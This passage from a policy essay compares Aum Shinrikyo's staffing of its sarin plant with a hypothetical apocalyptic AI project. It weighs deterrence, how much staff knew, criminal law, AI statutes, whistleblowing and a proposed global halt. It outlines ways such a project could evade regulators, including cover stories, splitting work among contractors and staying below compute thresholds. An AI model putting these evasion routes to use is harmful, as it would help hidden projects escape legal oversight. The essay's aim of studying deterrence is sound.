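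Stigma aimed only at the wish to see humanity replaced avoids much of this. It would not harm ordinary researchers, and in the last row of the table it keeps the specialist out as surely as stigma against the whole profession would. But it would also teach people who hold the view to stop saying so. Some of them now say it at symposiums and to reporters, which is one of the few ways that colleagues and governments can find out who they are.

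### People with no career left to lose

These incentives have little effect on someone who has already given up his profession. Aum's resident scientists had done so before they committed any crime, and many had also handed over their property. Such a man no longer wants what he would lose by being struck off a professional register or reported to his university. These threats also have little effect on a retired expert or someone whose profession has already expelled him.

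An offer is somewhat more useful, since it can give back some of what he gave up. In the earlier example, after two years in the group, leaving was worth only 10 to the isolated specialist, while staying was worth 25 when his chance of punishment was 0.3. If he had committed no crime, a job and a home worth more than 25 would be enough to bring him out. A government could promise these in advance to anyone who left, much as the grants gave Soviet scientists a living if they stayed at home.

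The promise would have to reach him, and he would have to believe it. It would also have to compete with his belief in the cause. If two more years inside raised the value he places on the cause from 15 to 100, staying would be worth 110, and even the best-paid AI job in the example, at 60, would not persuade him to leave.

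## Would a recruit know what the project is for?

Threats, better offers and disgrace can influence specialists only if they know what they would be joining. In Aum Shinrikyo, about a dozen insiders carried out the murders and attacks, while ordinary followers helped to staff the weapons plants, "likely often unknowingly", as Bleek writes. An apocalyptic AI project could probably keep its staff in ignorance more easily, because its daily work would look less suspicious.

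### What Aum's followers knew

About 100 followers built and ran the plant where Aum tried to make sarin in bulk. Danzig and colleagues found that nearly all members outside the leadership were ignorant to some degree. Some did not connect Aum with any particular violence. Others accepted the leaders' explanation that the group had to prepare to be attacked, perhaps with the same weapons it was developing.

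Even Tsuchiya, the chemist, heard this story, and at first his task was only to identify poisons. But after he made a small sample, Murai asked for about 70 tonnes. That was far more than anyone would need to learn how to detect the poison, so from then on Tsuchiya had good reason to doubt the story. He says he was reluctant to make so much.

Aum also hid its purpose from the companies that supplied it. It set up two shell companies to buy chemicals, and it rented equipment from a well-known Japanese firm. In early 1995, when Aum expected a police raid, Murai hung plastic sheeting on the outside of the plant and put a statue of the Buddha at the entrance.

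The evidence that workers didn't know the plant's purpose is not very strong. Danzig and colleagues spoke mostly to senior members, and any follower who had worked at the plant had good reason to claim ignorance afterwards. People who had given up their homes and savings for Asahara may also have preferred not to ask. But the court record fits the general picture. Prosecutors brought 192 indictments over Aum's crimes, according to *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant*, and Bleek puts the group's membership in Japan at about 10,000. Even if each indictment had named a different person, 98% of the members would never have faced trial.

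### An ordinary employer

A leader could hide an AI project inside a start-up, a research group or a series of contracts. Engineers at start-ups are used to founders who talk about transforming the world, and they expect some secrecy because young companies often hide their plans from competitors. A research group could claim to study dangerous models to prevent harm, as safety researchers do when they remove models' safeguards or train them to misbehave. This cover story would resemble Aum's claim that its work was for defence, but recruits would find it harder to see through because there would be no equivalent of the order for 70 tonnes.

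Contractors might know the least. A leader could pay one firm to prepare data, another to adapt a model and a third to run the servers, and none of them would see the whole plan. But people who do not know a system's purpose are less likely to notice that it is unfit for that purpose, and somebody close to the leader would still have to combine the firms' work. A project that needed only two to ten specialists to adapt an open-weight model would have few people to deceive, but dividing the work would be harder because each specialist would see much of it.

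The leader's published opinions might not help a recruit much either. Several well-known people in AI have welcomed the idea of a successor to humanity, and an engineer who joins one of their companies learns what his employer believes but not whether there is a plan to act on it.

The earlier inequality can show how ignorance weakens a threat. Let q be the specialist's own estimate of the chance that the project has a criminal purpose, and suppose he expects punishment only if it does. He then joins if

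w + v − q·p·s > o

In the example, w is 25, s is 50, o is 20, and v, now the value he places on the project's stated purpose, is 5. If p is 0.3, he stays out only if q is above two thirds. Even if the police were certain to catch him, he would join if q was below 0.2. Longer sentences would make little difference to someone who thinks q is one in a hundred.

The formula leaves out the recruit's own wish for humanity to survive. Suppose he counts his part in a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. A one per cent suspicion that he was contributing to one would then lower his expected payoff by 10, enough to make him indifferent between joining and staying out even if the police posed no threat. Evidence about the project's purpose would deter a specialist like this more than a heavier penalty would.

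But a specialist who believes the result will come anyway, like the AI lab employee who spoke to Teslo, would not weigh the whole loss in deciding whether to join. He might join even if he fairly strongly suspected the project's purpose, and the threat of punishment still matters for him.

### Knowledge and guilt

Courts seldom convict people of serious crimes that they did not know they were helping to commit. An Aum case shows how much can depend on this. In May 1995 members posted a book containing a bomb to the governor of Tokyo, and it went off when an official opened it. Prosecutors accused Naoko Kikuchi, a follower who had spent 17 years on the run, of carrying chemicals to the flat where the others made the bomb. The Religious Information Research Center, a Japanese institute, describes her 2014 trial, which ended in a conviction. An appeal court acquitted her because it found too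 little proof that she had known the others meant to kill anyone with the chemicals, and the Supreme Court of Japan (2017) dismissed the prosecutors' appeal.

In another case, the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the death sentence of a senior member who had helped make sarin and handed it over for the attack in Matsumoto. He had also taken part in a conspiracy against three people whom Aum regarded as obstacles. He and Kikuchi had both passed on materials, but the courts were sure that he had known what they were for and not sure that Kikuchi had.

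American law goes further in punishing people who help from a distance. A federal statute makes it a crime to provide money, training, expert advice or one's own labour while knowing or intending that it will be used for certain violent crimes. These include attacks with chemical or biological weapons and conspiracies to murder people abroad, so the statute might cover an engineer who knowingly helped a leader kill people with AI. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if someone dies.

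Another federal statute bans the same kinds of help to any foreign organisation that the government has listed as terrorist. The defendant must know that the organisation is on the list or engages in terrorism, but he need not intend to further its violence, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2010. This solves much of the problem of ignorance, because people can look up which organisations they must not work for. The statute would not help against an American start-up, which the government cannot list, or against a foreign project that nobody had identified.

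Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, so an engineer who knows of no crime cannot be a conspirator. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld an appeal court's decision to overturn the convictions of people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers, because prosecutors had not shown that the sellers knew of the distillers' conspiracy. Many of the people an apocalyptic project depended on, such as chip dealers and data contractors, would be in a similar position.

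American courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A jury could therefore convict an engineer who was almost sure that his employer meant to kill people and asked his colleagues not to show him the plans, but not one who merely thought it possible and never asked. This gives a mildly suspicious engineer a reason not to ask, since he could become guilty if he learned of the plan and kept working.

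### Japan's missing offence

Until the spring of 1995, Japan had no law against making poison gas. Soil that police took from outside Aum's plant in late 1994 contained traces of sarin production. Danzig and colleagues write that the police still could not charge Aum with making sarin and needed evidence of a specific murder, assault or kidnapping. Eventually a fingerprint linked a member to a kidnapping, and the police planned to raid the group on 22 March 1995, but Aum attacked the subway two days earlier.

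Prosecutors later found a partial substitute in the offence of preparing for murder, which is among the charges in Asahara's trial judgment, published by the Courts of Japan. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the plant among the 13 cases in which courts convicted him, because he had nearly finished it and begun to run it in order to kill large numbers of people. Preparing for murder carries at most two years in prison and requires proof of a murderous purpose, which the police would have found very hard to establish before the attack. The offence would also not have covered a follower who sincerely believed that the plant was for defence.

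Japan's parliament passed two laws within about a month of the subway attack. One banned the manufacture and possession of chemical weapons, which Japan needed to do anyway to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention it had signed in 1993. The other punishes unauthorised manufacture or possession of sarin and similar poisons with up to seven years in prison, or up to ten if the maker means to endanger the public by releasing the poison. Anyone who knowingly supplies money, land, buildings or equipment for making the poison faces up to three years.

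After these changes, prosecutors had to prove only that a chemist knew what he was making, not that he wanted to kill anyone. A law like this in 1993 would have covered Tsuchiya from his first sample, whatever he believed about Aum's need for protection, and would have given the police grounds to search the plant. It would not have covered labourers who did not know what the plant produced.

### Whom the AI laws bind

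No statute now in force in the United States, the European Union or Japan appears to make it a crime for an individual to build an AI system with the intent to commit mass killing. Laws on chemical and biological weapons do criminalize development based on its intended purpose. In the United States, anyone who knowingly develops a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. It is a lesser crime to possess an agent of a kind or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose would reasonably justify, so prosecutors can sometimes bring a case based on possession when they cannot prove intent.

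The EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are mainly aimed at companies. A Texas law in force since January 2026 also applies to individuals.

| Law | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly those who put AI on the market or into use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for banned practices |
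| California | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Large developers, on similar thresholds | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Texas | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | $200,000 per violation |

A secret project could easily avoid the first three. The EU law exempts most research and testing before a model's release, so it would hardly affect a leader who kept his model to himself until he used it. A project that trained something like Kimi K2.5 would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about a seventeenth as many. It would also fall below 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks and imposes stricter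 duties. A leader who adapted an existing model would use far fewer operations.

None of these laws requires an ordinary engineer to find out what his employer intends. He might lose his job if the company is fined, but he does not face prison under them.

Texas comes closest to banning AI systems based on their maker's purpose. Its law prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of inciting people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. But the penalties are civil, and the ban would not cover an AI system that killed people directly, without inciting anyone.

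A leader who planned to kill people with AI could still be charged with conspiracy or attempted murder under the general law, and so could anyone who knowingly helped him. Proving the plan early enough would be difficult, because a training run looks like a step towards a product, much as Aum's plant might have looked like any other chemical works if nobody had known what was inside.

Legislators can define an AI crime by its purpose. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed an offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. A similar offence for AI tools designed for mass killing would be easy to write but harder to enforce. Investigators can test whether a model has been adapted to produce abuse images, but a model meant to end humanity might differ from a commercial one only in the instructions its owner gave it.

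### Asking questions and informing staff

One remedy is to require people to ask what a project is for. American export rules already come close to this. They restrict the help that Americans may give to weapons programmes abroad, and the chip rule of 2022 extended them. Under these rules, a person can count as knowing something if he was aware that it was highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if he ignored warning signs.

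An equivalent rule for AI might apply to sensitive work, such as removing a model's safeguards. Before starting, an engineer or contractor would have to record who the client was, who owned it and what the model was for. An apocalyptic leader would lie, but staff could compare the lie with the work they were doing, and prosecutors might find a false statement about a client easier to prove than a wish to end humanity.

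Punishing specialists who fail to ask what their work is for would mostly burden honest researchers. Students and volunteers who publish software cannot know everyone who will use it, and a small laboratory has no legal department to keep the records. Employers who feared prosecution might turn away applicants from certain countries, much as the China Initiative frightened scientists of Chinese descent. A modest professional fine would do less damage than a criminal charge but would also deter fewer people.

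A government that had discovered a project's purpose could instead tell the project's staff. An engineer who had been officially warned could no longer plead ignorance, and one who had only wanted a job would have a strong reason to leave. But the warning would alert the leader, who might destroy evidence or attack early, as Aum did when it learned of the planned raid. A mistaken warning could ruin a lawful company, so a court should examine the evidence first, though this would take time.

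### Protecting people who report

A specialist who became suspicious would need someone to tell. Barnett and colleagues want protected channels for insiders to report dangerous AI development, along with auditors who work inside the companies. They see no technical obstacle to the channels but expect that placing the auditors would take significant effort.

California's law protects AI company employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. Other employees have to rely on the state's general protection for people who report violations of the law. The EU's whistleblower rules cover more kinds of worker, including contractors, trainees and suppliers' staff. They have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but much of an unreleased project's work would not breach it.

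A report to the police may achieve little if the work itself is not a crime. Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan in early 1994. If a follower had told the police then that Aum was making it, they might have investigated, but they had little legal power to stop the work.

Reporting would also harm some innocent people. Suppose 100,000 people work on AI for harmless employers and ten work for an apocalyptic one. If 0.5% of the 100,000 report a suspicion each year, and half of the ten do, the authorities receive 500 mistaken reports and five correct ones. A public inquiry into every report could drive investors and customers away from hundreds of lawful companies, and paying bounties would probably attract more mistaken reports. Confidential checks by people who understand the technology would reduce the harm, but investigators would still have to tell an odd research project from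 a murderous one, which the Japanese police failed to do with Aum.

### Limits on the research itself

A ban on certain kinds of AI development would avoid the question of purpose, because the work itself would be the offence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, argues that governments should build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. It proposes that this lead to a moratorium lasting until researchers could justify resuming work, perhaps decades later. The paper's main concern is that companies will lose control of their own systems, but it also rates the risk of deliberate misuse as low under a halt and high under light regulation like today's.

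Such a treaty could do for AI staff what the 1995 laws did for Japanese chemists. If every large training run had to take place in a registered data centre, an engineer would not need to guess the leader's motives, because an unregistered site would already be a warning sign. It would also be harder for him to claim that he had believed a cover story about safety research.

Barnett and colleagues would extend the limits beyond large training runs. They suggest that governments ban the most dangerous research on algorithms, monitor researchers' computers to enforce the ban, and have developers instruct AI models not to help with prohibited work. They think defining the banned research and monitoring researchers would both take significant effort.

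These measures would restrict thousands of people to restrain a few. A mathematician who found a faster way to train models might not know whether her result was legal until she asked an official, and she might choose another subject to be safe. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand international authority over AI, but argue that waiting would require more invasive controls later. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits, and they see a moderate risk that it would lock in a bad political order.

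Once a capable open-weight model is available, a small project could still escape detection, because a few engineers could adapt the model without a large training run or any original research. The treaty would detect them only if it also covered ordinary machines. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computing power. In either case, governments would have to monitor people who had never trained a model.
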